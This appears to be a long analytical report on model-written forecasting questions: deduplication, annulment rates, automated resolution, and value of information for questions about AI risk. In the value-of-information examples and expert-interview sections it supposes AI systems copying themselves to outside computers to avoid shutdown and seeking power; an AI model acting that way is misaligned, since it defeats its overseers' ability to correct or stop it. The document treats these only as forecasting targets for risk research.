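These thresholds need testing before they are reused in another pipeline, because different embedding models give different scores to the same pair. A low threshold is safer when a model judges each flagged pair afterwards, since a false alarm then leads to one extra model call rather than the automatic deletion of a good question.

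None of these methods is designed to find shared causes. The questions about nationalization and cybersecurity laws differ in wording and meaning, so they could pass every check. A more direct method is to ask a human or AI forecaster how much learning the answer to one question would change their forecast for the other. 100 questions form 4,950 pairs, which would be tedious for a person to compare but feasible for a model.

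### Checking what slipped through

After removing duplicates, Bosse and colleagues drew 15 random pairs of questions from each of their 12 topic groups and had GPT-5.2 rate how similar the two questions in each pair were. It rated none of the 180 pairs as duplicates, and they took this as confirmation that the removal had worked.

Checking random pairs is a weak test for rare duplicates. The 12 groups contain about 135,000 possible pairs. In the largest group, a question with one duplicate forms one duplicate pair and 335 other pairs, so a random draw will almost always miss the duplicate. The check would have found no duplicates about 61% of the time if one question in five had a duplicate in its group, and about 8% of the time even if every question had one.

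GPT-5.2 rated four pairs as "quite similar", meaning that they differed only in details such as dates or thresholds. Two of these were among the 15 pairs from the group on the COP30 climate talks. At that rate, about 54 of the group's 406 pairs would be close variations, though an estimate from two cases could be far off. A much better test would compare each question with its ten nearest neighbours, as *Beyond Reasoning* does, because any duplicates should be among them.

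### Why models repeat themselves

When people ask a model for an idea 50 times in separate conversations, it has no access to its earlier answers, so it may repeat the same idea many times. Using several models may not help much if they tend to produce the same ideas.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested over 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests and found both problems. When 25 models were each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time, Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers formed just two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Across the requests, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

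Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) challenged this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, arguing that the original test was too easy because it compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. They instead measured the similarity between pairs of answers that answered the same request with different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained, but less than the original comparison suggested.

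A river metaphor and a thief metaphor can score above 0.8 for similarity, so two distinct questions about AI-enabled cyberattacks can too. That is a good reason to have a model judge whether each pair is a duplicate.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the "two clusters" were one common metaphor and many rare ones. Of 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, 80.5% included a river. In the data that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, from 43 models, 90.2% included a river and only 3.3% included weaving. However, time was an unusually repetitive topic, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Testing whether models repeat themselves more than people do would require answers from people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

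Asking for originality seems to make models repeat their most common idea less often, without clearly adding new ideas. Across 12 topics, telling models to act as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid what most models would say, cut that idea's share from 48% to about 35%, excluding answers too unclear to classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could be chance.

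Neither study asked for forecasting questions, so questions about AI risk could repeat much more or less often. The results still suggest that someone who wants 100 different questions should start from varied texts instead of asking a model for "100 creative questions" or combining lists from three models. Starting from news articles doesn't prevent all repetition, because many newspapers cover the same event. Bosse and colleagues generated 1,499 questions from unfiltered news articles, and 121 of them were about diplomacy over the war in Gaza.

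### When overlap is useful

A date ladder shows when forecasters expect something to happen. If they give an AI-enabled blackout of a major city a 5% chance by 2028, 20% by 2030 and 35% by 2035, they think there is a 15% chance that it will happen between the first two deadlines. A government deciding how quickly to protect its power grid would learn more from all three numbers than from any one of them.

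Overlap can also expose bad forecasts before the questions resolve. A forecaster who gives an event a 25% chance of happening by 2028 but a 20% chance by 2030 has made a mistake. Paleka and colleagues built ten kinds of consistency check on this principle. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, two paraphrases must get the same probability, and an event can't be more likely than something it implies. They had GPT-4o write the related questions and used another model call to reject any that didn't have the intended logical relationship. Forecasters that contradicted themselves less tended to have better Brier scores, and for some checks the correlation was above 0.9.

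Hillebrandt kept both genuine duplicate pairs in the final report because questions drawn from different papers may frame the same event in usefully different ways. Readers can then compare the forecasts. A large gap between them may mean that at least one is wrong or that the questions' criteria differ more than their titles suggest. When scoring forecasters, the organiser can first average the scores within each pair or ladder so that each pair or ladder counts as one question.

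## How good are model-written questions when they are tested?

Bosse and colleagues ran the fullest test of model-written questions so far, on their own set of 1,499. They hired an expert to resolve some of the questions and outside forecasters to rate others, then had AI forecasters of different strengths answer all of them. They work for FutureSearch, which built the pipeline, so they had a stake in a good result.

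### Three annulments in 100

The expert resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and annulled three, all because the data were missing. To estimate the rate for the whole set, Bosse and colleagues used a standard Bayesian method. Before counting anything, they treated every annulment rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior and write it Beta(1, 1). Each annulled question adds one to the first number and each sound question adds one to the second, so 3 annulments and 97 sound questions give Beta(4, 98). The estimate is the mean of that distribution:

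Estimated annulment rate = (3 + 1) / (100 + 2) ≈ 3.9%

This estimate is a little above 3% because the prior has the same effect as adding two questions, one annulled and one sound. The middle 95% of the distribution runs from 1.1% to 8.4%. In a set of 1,499 questions, that is about 16 to 126 that should be annulled, with a central estimate of 59. If the annulment caused by the government shutdown doesn't count against the pipeline, the same formula gives 2.9%.

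The share of questions with a gap in their criteria is probably higher, because a gap leads to annulment only if something happens that the criteria don't clearly cover. Polymarket's question about Zelenskyy's suit was poorly worded, but it would have resolved without an argument if he had worn army fatigues throughout June 2025.

In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), also at FutureSearch, reviewed the same questions to build a new benchmark and dropped 82 of them (5.5%). Some had ambiguous criteria, a risk of incorrect resolution, or an outcome that people could have known before the question was posed. Others had become misleading because the dates of writing the questions, saving the web pages and resolving the answers didn't line up, which isn't always a flaw in the question itself. They don't say how many questions they dropped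 for each reason, and they removed doubtful cases to be safe. The 5.5% is therefore not a second estimate of the annulment rate, but it makes a much higher rate less likely.

### What outside forecasters thought

The forecasters whom Bosse and colleagues hired gave each of 149 questions one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | A good question | 112 | 75.2% |
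| Soft reject | It can resolve, but is trivial or otherwise uninteresting | 25 | 16.8% |
| Hard reject | It is ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and unlikely to resolve successfully | 12 | 8.1% |

The paper lists 122 accepted questions, which must be a misprint for 112. With 122, the three verdicts would add up to 159 instead of 149, and 75.2% of 149 is 112.

The forecasters rejected one in four of these questions, even though the pipeline's quality and ambiguity verifiers had given all of them the top rating. The forecasters judged 8.1% to be flawed, while the expert annulled only 3%. Chance could explain that difference in samples this small, but some gap is likely because raters consider everything that might happen, while a resolver only has to deal with what did happen.

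The better questions in the set are carefully written. Liptay and colleagues reprint one on whether ASUU, the union of Nigerian university lecturers, would declare a nationwide strike lasting at least seven consecutive days between October 15 and December 31, 2025. Under the question's criteria, whether a strike is nationwide depends on the scope of the union's declaration, so nobody has to check every campus. Seven days means 168 hours, and a strike that starts before October 15 doesn't qualify, even if it continues past that date. The pipeline had finished writing its questions by October 2, and the union began a two-week warning strike on October 13. Without the rule about earlier start dates, people could have argued about whether that strike counted. The union suspended it on October 22 and signed an agreement with the government in December, so the answer was No.

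### Mistakes in automatic resolution

Bosse and colleagues also compared the expert's 100 answers with those of their automated resolver, the three Gemini agents with Opus as tiebreaker. The resolver made four errors. It answered Yes to one question that should have been No, No to one that should have been Yes, and answered two that it should have annulled. The Beta method gives an estimated error rate of 4.9%, with an interval of 1.6% to 9.8%.

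Only two of the four errors were plainly wrong answers. The resolver's larger weakness was that it rarely annulled questions. It annulled only one of the three questions in the sample that needed it. Across the whole set, it annulled five questions, or 0.3%, while the expert's sample suggests it should have annulled about 59. About fifty questions therefore probably have a recorded answer when they should have been annulled.

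If Bosse and colleagues had used the resolver to measure the annulment rate, they would have reported 0.3%, less than a tenth of the rate the expert found. In other evaluations, an annulment rate measured only by a model is weak evidence of question quality unless somebody has checked how readily that model annuls questions.

The design also limits which mistakes the fourth agent, Opus, can catch, because it received only the questions on which the three Gemini agents disagreed. They agreed on 1,368 of the 1,499 questions, and any mistake they shared on those would have gone through. The two Gemini agents with the same prompt disagreed on 70 questions, and each disagreed with the differently prompted agent on about 100, so varying the prompt exposed more doubtful cases than running the same prompt again.

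### Are they better than Metaculus' questions?

Bosse and colleagues compare their 3.9% with a historical annulment rate of about 8% at Metaculus, and conclude that their system's questions are at least as good as human-curated ones. The interval of 1.1% to 8.4% barely includes 8%. Under their uniform prior, there is about a 3.5% chance that the pipeline's true rate is above 8%. If 8% were the right comparison, the evidence would favour the pipeline fairly strongly.

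The comparison with Metaculus is weak, partly because FutureSearch gives the 8% figure without a source or time period. The pipeline's questions all ended within about three months, while some on Metaculus stay open for years, which leaves more time for a data source to close or a company to change its name. The pipeline's questions are also mostly about policy, economics, diplomacy and court cases, while Metaculus has many about science and technology. Metaculus may have different standards for annulling questions too, since it has to defend its decisions to forecasters who lose points because of them.

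Metaculus' tournaments for forecasting bots are a closer match. Their questions resolve within a few months, and Metaculus says its own experienced writers write and curate them. In each tournament, a team of professional forecasters, called Pros, also answers about 100 of the questions. The annulment counts come from Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*, its report on the following quarter, and its *FutureEval Spring Results*.

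| Question set | Annulled | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bosse and colleagues, hand-resolved sample | 3 of 100 | 3.0% |
| Metaculus, first quarter of 2025, all questions | 15 of 424 | 3.5% |
| Metaculus, first quarter of 2025, Pro questions | 2 of 100 | 2.0% |
| Metaculus, second quarter of 2025, Pro questions | 4 of 100 | 4.0% |
| Metaculus, spring 2026, all questions | 30 of 327 | 9.2% |
| Metaculus, spring 2026, Pro questions | 1 of 100 | 1.0% |

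Altogether, Metaculus annulled 7 of the 300 Pro questions, or 2.3%. The pipeline looks about equal to professional writers when compared with that rate, and much better when compared with the rate for spring 2026 as a whole.

Metaculus annulled only 1 of the 100 Pro questions from the spring but 29 of the 227 that only bots answered, even though it drew the Pro questions largely at random from the same weekly batches. Chance would almost never produce so large a gap, and Metaculus doesn't explain it. Staff may check questions more carefully when paid professionals will spend three days on them, or the professionals may point out problems in time for them to be fixed. Either way, an annulment rate seems to depend on how a platform checks and fixes its questions as well as on who wrote them.

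For questions lasting a few months, the pipeline's annulment rate is about the same as experienced people's. The stronger claim that it beats them depends on the 8% figure.

Bosse and colleagues also point out that 29% of their questions resolved Yes, close to the roughly 30% on Metaculus. This is weak evidence of quality, because a badly written set could easily fall within the range seen in Metaculus' own tournaments, where 20% of yes-or-no questions resolved Yes in the second quarter of 2025 and 33% in spring 2026.

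### Metaculus' automated tournament

Metaculus also runs MiniBench, a series of two-week tournaments, each with about 60 questions that software both creates and resolves. This lets developers test their bots quickly, but according to Metaculus' *MiniBench*, the speed sacrifices some question quality, by which it means length, diversity and quantity. Metaculus (2026) expects the automation to make the results "slightly noisier".

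Metaculus' admission that automation sacrifices some question quality is not good evidence against model-written questions. According to its *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting*, the MiniBench questions came from public data sources such as stock prices, Google Trends and FRED, a database of economic statistics. Metaculus planned to add questions written by language models later. The three qualities it names also don't include ambiguity. A question about next week's share price can be short and repetitive and still resolve perfectly. None of these announcements gives an annulment rate for MiniBench, which would help, particularly if it separated model-written questions from the rest.

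### Do better forecasters get better scores?

A strong forecaster will do no better than a weak one on a question set full of wrong answers or outcomes that are unpredictable or obvious, so Bosse and colleagues checked whether stronger models scored better. One model searched the web, and then the same model or another used what it found to estimate a probability.

| Forecasting model | Research by | Brier score | Calibration error | Refinement |
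|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.134 | 0.013 | 0.085 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.018 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 | 0.155 | 0.015 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.022 | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.179 | 0.026 | 0.054 |

The ranking is very stable. Bosse and colleagues randomly resampled the questions 10,000 times, and Gemini 3 Pro came first every time. All five models also beat the score of about 0.21 that a forecaster would get by answering 29% to every question.

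The last two columns help explain the ranking. Calibration error measures how far a forecaster's probabilities are from how often the events happen. Refinement measures how well the forecaster separates the questions that resolve Yes from those that resolve No. With b as the share of questions that resolve Yes, they combine like this:

Brier score = calibration error − refinement + b(1 − b)

Here b is 0.291, so the last term is 0.206 for every model. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash is 0.045, of which 0.013 comes from calibration and 0.031 from refinement (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). Because so many of the questions ask whether an institution will meet a deadline, a model could improve its calibration simply by being more sceptical about everything, but that wouldn't improve its refinement. Most of the gap therefore comes from how well the models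 distinguish likelier events from less likely ones, which is the skill a good question set should reward.

The models that scored 0.134 and 0.179 also worked from different research, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the model. Among the three models that used GPT-5's research, scores ranged only from 0.134 to 0.155. Gemini 3 Pro was also the main resolver, so its score may have benefited slightly if it misread a question the same way when forecasting and resolving. About two in 100 Yes-or-No answers were wrong, so this advantage can't have been large.

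Bosse and colleagues tried to show that more research improves forecasts, as a more intelligent model does. For 500 of the questions, an agent wrote three to five smaller questions, GPT-5 researched and forecast those, and Gemini 3 Pro received the results before answering. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, an improvement that held in 94.4% of redrawn samples. All of the improvement came from calibration, where the error fell from 0.026 to 0.008. Refinement got slightly worse, falling from 0.091 to 0.083. The extra research seems to have made the model's probabilities more sensible overall without helping it tell which events would happen. It also took place two days after the original research, so it may have picked up fresh news.

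A good ranking is evidence about the set as a whole, which can rank forecasters well even if many of its questions are poor. If half of the questions had obvious answers, every model would score close to zero on them, and the other half would still put the models in order. A thousand questions about football results, unrelated to AI risk, could also rank forecasters. The ranking is therefore consistent with the outside forecasters' verdict that a quarter of the questions were not worth accepting.

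### The same questions with newer forecasters

Liptay and colleagues repeated the exercise with models from 2026 on the 1,417 questions they had kept. Given Gemini 3 Pro's research and prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.129, compared with 0.138 for the older model. Among agents that did their own research, Opus 4.6 scored 0.131, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.143, GPT-5.4 0.151 and Grok 4.20 Beta 0.165. FutureSearch's purpose-built system scored 0.119, though Liptay and colleagues warn that they may have tuned it too closely to these questions. Stronger forecasters still scored better, so the questions had not become too easy for them.

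Dropping the 82 questions raised Gemini 3 Pro's own score from 0.134 to 0.138, so the model must have done unusually well on them, averaging roughly 0.06. One would expect this if some of the answers were already public when it made its forecasts.

Liptay and colleagues also had Opus 4.6 make eight attempts at each of 200 questions that had proved difficult. Its forecasts were on the right side of 50% in every attempt for 36 questions, in some attempts for 75, and in none for 89. They suggest that the saved web pages may have lacked the necessary information, that the question may have been too hard, or that something unlikely may have happened. An incorrectly recorded answer would produce the same result, and questions with such errors would tend to collect in this group because good forecasters keep missing them. Checking those 89 first could therefore be a way to find faulty questions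 with little effort.

### Answering with the article in hand

Chandak and colleagues gave the language model Qwen3-32B each question in OpenForesight together with the news article it came from. The model produced the expected answer 95% of the time, and they take this as confirmation that the questions are valid. The figure looks similar to FutureSearch's, where 96% of questions were sound.

Having a model answer a question from its source article confirms only that the article contains the stated answer. Suppose a question asks which company will launch a new AI chip in May, and the article is about Nvidia. The model will answer Nvidia even if two other companies also launched chips that month and the question has three correct answers. It will also answer Nvidia if the question's background gives the answer away, or if the answer was already common knowledge in April. The extra correct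 answers would confuse a forecaster, who would also learn nothing from a question that leaks its answer. FutureSearch's expert had only the question, its criteria and whatever sources existed afterwards, which is closer to real use.

The test set that Chandak and colleagues built is more informative. They had o4-mini-high, a stronger writer than the one behind OpenForesight, produce 1,000 questions from five news outlets. Another model, grok-4.1-fast, could answer 85% of them by searching the web without seeing the source article. The other 15% may have been unanswerable or just hard to look up. The researchers removed questions whose answers were available too early, then reviewed the rest by hand and kept 302, rejecting roughly half of those that had passed the automatic checks. They could be strict because they wanted a small, high-quality set, but keeping about half is still well below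 95%.

### One prompt or a whole pipeline

These results seem to conflict with Good Judgment's exercise, in which a professional question writer found serious faults in the drafts of four leading chatbots. The obvious explanation is that the chatbots had a single prompt and nobody filtered their output, while FutureSearch discarded about eight out of nine drafts.

A more recent experiment suggests that this is only part of the explanation. In *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), eight models each wrote one question for each of 293 Polymarket markets. They worked from a single prompt, with up to ten news articles for background and no web search. Each question had to resolve within a given 30-day period and bear on the market's question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then searched the news and decided whether each question had a clear answer.

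| Question writer | Resolvable |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 93.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 92.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data ended in September 2021, did about as well as the best models of early 2026. Writing a question that can be resolved within a month evidently isn't difficult for a language model that is given recent news. About 5% of Opus 4.6's unfiltered questions were unresolvable, close to the 3.9% that FutureSearch estimated after running all its verifiers.

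The two figures come from different judges, and a model's judgement may be too generous, as it was when Gemini resolved the FutureSearch questions. Dai and colleagues had people check about 20 questions from each writer. The automatic label was right 96.9% of the time, and the date was usually right too. This suggests that most of the answers are reliable, but a sample of about 160 questions contains too few unresolvable ones to show how many the model wrongly accepted.

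Good Judgment also applied a different standard. Adler, who judged the chatbots' drafts, wanted questions that would help somebody understand the war in Ukraine. Judged by annulment rate, ChatGPT's questions about the UN and many of Grok's late-resolving ones would have counted as successes, because they would have resolved in the end. Only questions like Gemini's on casualties and Claude's on sanctions would have counted as failures. The war was also a harder topic, since most of FutureSearch's questions came from news stories that point to a vote, a court ruling or a published statistic.

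Models from 2025 and 2026 write questions that usually resolve, but people who know the subject find many of them not worth asking, so the professionals' complaint is consistent with the low annulment rates. FutureSearch's raters made a milder form of the same complaint when they called 16.8% of the questions left after heavy filtering trivial or uninteresting. To measure how much the filtering helped, forecasters would have to rate a mix of discarded and accepted drafts without knowing which were which.

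### No test on AI risk

No published test measures how often model-written questions about AI risk, or about AI in general, need annulment, how many of them experts would accept, or how often an automated resolver resolves them incorrectly. None of FutureSearch's topic groups is about AI. Dai and colleagues chose their markets from everything on Polymarket except sport, cryptocurrency and weather, and give no separate figure for AI. Metaculus' tournaments do include questions about AI, but people wrote or curated them, and the annulment counts aren't split by topic.

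Some of the existing numbers probably apply to questions on AI risk. The largest group in the FutureSearch set, with 337 questions, is about regulatory and policy decisions, and a question on whether a parliament will pass an AI bill by December is much like those. An annulment rate of a few percent would be a reasonable guess for such questions, but a poor one for a question about what an AI company has found in its own models, which the company may never publish, or for a question that stays open until 2030.

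Hillebrandt's 16 questions on AI risk will provide some evidence when they resolve in late 2027, but not much. Even if none of them needs annulment, the method that gave 3.9% for FutureSearch would put the true annulment rate between 0.1% and 19.5%. Distinguishing a 4% rate from an 8% rate with reasonable confidence would take about 550 questions from each source. Resolving 550 questions by hand, at 13 minutes each, would take one person about 120 hours.

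## Do the questions tell us anything important about AI risk?

"Will OpenAI release a model with a number in its name before July 2027?" is a clear question, but the answer wouldn't change anybody's mind about AI risk. The question therefore has no value of information, which is how much you should expect the answer to change your view of something more important.

### Working out what an answer is worth

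Suppose you think there is a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. You also think there is a 20% chance that, by 2030, investigators will catch an AI system copying itself to outside computers to avoid a shutdown. You would raise your estimate of catastrophe to 6% if they do and lower it to 1% if they don't.

These numbers have to average out to what you believe now, and they do: 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2%. If they averaged 3%, your estimate should already be 3%. The expected shift is the size of each change, weighted by how likely it is:

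Expected shift = 0.2 × (6 − 2) + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.6 percentage points

Either answer to the question about model names would leave your estimate at 2%, so the expected shift is zero. The expected shift can also be small for a question about a dramatic event, if the event is unlikely enough. If an event with a 0.1% chance of happening would raise your estimate to 50%, the expected shift is only about 0.1 percentage points.

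Percentage points make it hard to compare people. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't lower it by more than 0.1 points, however good the news. Researchers therefore often measure uncertainty in bits, using a quantity called entropy. For a probability p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit at 50% and 0 when you are certain. If q is the chance that the near-term question resolves Yes, and your estimate of catastrophe would become p₁ after a Yes and p₀ after a No, then:

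Value of information = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)

In the example, you start with 0.141 bits of uncertainty about whether the catastrophe will happen, and expect to have 0.130 left after learning the answer to the question about self-copying AI. The answer is therefore worth about 0.011 bits, or 8% of what you would gain from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

### Questions that came from interviews

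In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to write questions about AI risk with as much value of information as possible. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. The larger question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a world population below 5,000. They asked for events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change the interviewee's answer to that question, and offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

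A team of question writers turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 forecasting questions, so the interviewees didn't have to write resolution criteria. The team adjusted thresholds where the answer would otherwise have been too predictable. Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, then made a snap judgement on each question in about a minute. For a smaller selection, they spent around 20 minutes per question estimating how likely a Yes was and how likely extinction would be after a Yes. Their estimate after a No follows from these, because the Yes and No estimates, weighted by the probability of each answer, must average to their overall estimate of extinction.

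The researchers compared 13 of the interview questions with 10 of the most popular AI questions on the prediction platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. They measured how informative the questions were as a percentage of the maximum value of information. Among questions resolving in 2030, the interview questions were on average about nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among those resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance (p = .10).

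| Question | Origin | Value to superforecasters | Value to worried experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050, will AI unintentionally kill over a million people, followed by a response that experts judge ineffective? | Interview | 6.34% | Not asked |
| By 2030, will AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs? | Interview | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| By 2050, will developers have to shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power? | Interview | 1.59% | 3.00% |
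| By 2070, will there still be no AGI that passes tests of whether it is aligned with human aims? | Interview | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| By 2030, will an AI pass the Turing test set out in a well-known bet? | Platform | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| A question about AI-made movies | Platform | 0.00% | Not asked |
| A question about chess-playing language models | Platform | 0.00% | Not asked |

The question about movies had attracted 1,023 traders on Manifold, so popularity is a poor guide to value. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, because people there mostly ask questions, like the one about movies, out of interest in the topic and not to find warning signs of extinction.

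The interview questions resolving in 2030 were nine times as informative as the platform questions, but they still removed only about 1.2% of the forecasters' uncertainty on average, compared with about 0.1% for the platform questions. Someone who learned the answer to a typical interview question would be almost as unsure about extinction as before.

With only eight forecasters, one person can decide a ranking. The question about AI shutting people out of ordinary life ranked first among the 2030 questions because of one forecaster, who gave it a 0.5% chance but would have raised the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The question was worth 25% of the maximum for that person and an average of about 0.5% of the maximum for the other seven. Without it, the 2030 average would drop from 1.2% to about 0.8%, which is still several times the platforms' figure, so the overall result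 doesn't depend on this question. But no single question was significantly better than any other.

The forecasts themselves may be unreliable. Forecasters often struggled at first to give consistent answers, and the survey had to prompt them to revise. For example, someone who puts extinction at 1% can't consistently give a 50% chance to an event that would raise it to 10%, because half of 10% is already 5%. There is little evidence that people are accurate on conditional questions like these, or on anything several decades away.

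The measure also ignores when an answer arrives. The top question can resolve Yes only after AI has killed a million people, which is a very late warning. A question that scores 1% and resolves in 2028 could be more useful to a regulator than one that scores 6% and resolves in 2050.

### What would change a sceptic's mind

A question's value of information depends on whose beliefs the answer might change. The experts who rated the questions put the risk of extinction at about 17% on average, while the superforecasters put it at 0.25%. For the experts, the most informative question in the set was whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI by 2070. The superforecasters gained almost nothing from it, and on average a Yes would have made them slightly less worried, perhaps because they took it to mean that nobody had built AGI at all.

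The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the interview study, examined this disagreement more directly in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading, discussion and forecasting. The groups looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. At the end, the median worried participant still put that risk at 20% and the median sceptic at 0.12%.

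One of the strongest questions for both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics weren't persuaded by theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would move them. The worried group would be reassured if several more years of progress passed without one. Otherwise, the groups wanted to know different things:

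- The sceptics' best questions were mostly about lethal technologies and about AI systems seeking power in harmful ways.
- The worried group's best questions were mostly about alignment and whether research on it was succeeding.
- Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak questions for both, even though people discuss them all the time.

That last finding suggests a weakness in automated pipelines, because news stories and benchmark tables provide plenty of material on AI's economic effects and capabilities. A model could write a hundred sound questions from them without addressing anything either group was unsure about.

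Answering even the best questions would resolve little of the disagreement. The institute expected the answer to one of them to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of participants by about 1.2 points, or 5%. This is partly unavoidable, because people who expected one answer to bring them together would already disagree less. Much of the disagreement was also about what happens after 2030. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, so an answer in 2030 can't provide much evidence for one date over the other.

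Small changes in a question's wording can reverse how its answer shifts estimates of AI risk. In the interview study, experts thought extinction would be more likely if AI systems shut people out of ordinary life. A reader asked why such a warning wouldn't lower the risk by making governments act. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had judged each question. It added that in the eight-week project, the worried group would have become less worried after a series of warning events that killed many people or did great damage, mostly because they expected governments to act in response. If a model drafts a question about "a serious AI incident" without specifying the kind of harm, a Yes could therefore alarm some readers and reassure others.

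### A model's opinion of what matters

The interview method is expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest using language models to write or filter the questions. Hillebrandt's pipeline for turning research papers into questions about AI risk does something similar. After the first quality check, a model with web search rates each draft question from 0 to 100 on six components. Three come from a framework that philanthropists use to choose causes, and three come from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*.

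| Component | Weight | What the model rates |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.25 | Whether the answer would change policy or the use of resources |
| Neglectedness | 0.25 | How little research, data or forecasting already covers the question |
| Tractability | 0.20 | Whether there is enough evidence for a meaningful forecast |
| Soon | 0.10 | How quickly the question will resolve |
| Sudden | 0.10 | Whether the outcome is a single event rather than a gradual change |
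| Sharp | 0.10 | Whether the outcome could come without clear warning |

Priority = 0.25 × Importance + 0.25 × Neglectedness + 0.20 × Tractability + 0.10 × (Soon + Sudden + Sharp)

A draft must score at least 60 to continue, and no more than three drafts on the same topic can go through. Some filter is necessary, but this one doesn't measure value of information. Nobody in the pipeline is asked how likely a catastrophe is, or how that estimate would change if the question resolved Yes or No. Hillebrandt describes neglectedness as "marginal information value", but people may have neglected a question because the answer doesn't matter.

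The formula can pass an unimportant question and reject an important one. Suppose the model gives the question about numbers in model names 0 for importance, 50 for sharpness and 100 for everything else, since nobody studies the question and it will resolve soon. Its priority is 70, so it passes. Now suppose the question about self-copying AI gets 90 for importance but only 30 for neglectedness, because several organisations already test for this. With 50 for tractability, 50 for soonness, 60 for suddenness and 20 for sharpness, its priority is 53 and it fails, although it was worth 8% of the maximum in the first example. These ratings are invented, and the earlier quality check might well reject the question about model names, but the formula would not.

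Another problem is that Ord used the last three components to pick out dangers that need urgent attention, and a danger is worse if it comes without warning. But a near-term forecasting question is often meant to provide that warning, so gradual changes that people can track may be what a forecaster needs. The choice of weights can also favour some kinds of risk over others.

A rating could still be useful if it predicted what people find informative. The interview study suggests that predicting this is hard even for people who know the subject. Before surveying the worried experts, the researchers asked five colleagues who knew that group's views well to pick the questions those experts would value. For questions resolving by 2030, the colleagues' ratings had a strong negative correlation with the experts' own, and a question drawn at random from the bottom half came second. The colleagues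 did moderately well on questions resolving later, and the samples were tiny. Even so, a model's score needs checking against real forecasters before anyone relies on it.

### A test against market prices

Dai and colleagues have come closest to measuring whether models can write informative questions. In the experiment from the previous section, models wrote a question for each of many Polymarket markets, and the prompt told them that the question's answer should change forecasts of the market's outcome.

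To see whether it did, the researchers compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before the model's question resolved, p, with its average price in the 24 hours after, p′. They scored the change in bits:

Score = p′ log₂(p′ / p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′) / (1 − p))

A jump from 24% to 43%, for example, scores about 0.13 bits. The researchers can see only how the price moved after the actual answer, not how it would have moved after the other one, so the score for one question isn't its value of information. But if prices are fair, the average score over many questions estimates the same quantity as the entropy formula. Questions that couldn't be resolved scored zero.

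| Question writer | Average score (bits) | Average price change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.012 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.012 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 1.9 |
| A random moment | 0.007 | 1.9 |
| The best moment, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 | 13.1 |

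Prices move all the time, so the movement after a question resolves should be compared with the movement at a random moment in the same period. Only the top three models' questions were followed by significantly larger movements, and the researchers didn't correct for testing eight models. No writer could reach the hindsight figure, since it includes surprises. Still, the price moved only 0.8 points more after Opus's questions resolved than at a random moment.

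GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked second at writing resolvable questions but last at writing informative ones, so the two skills are different. Informativeness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with an index of model capability, so more capable models seem to write more informative questions. That is encouraging for newer models, which the experiment couldn't include because their training data might have included the outcomes.

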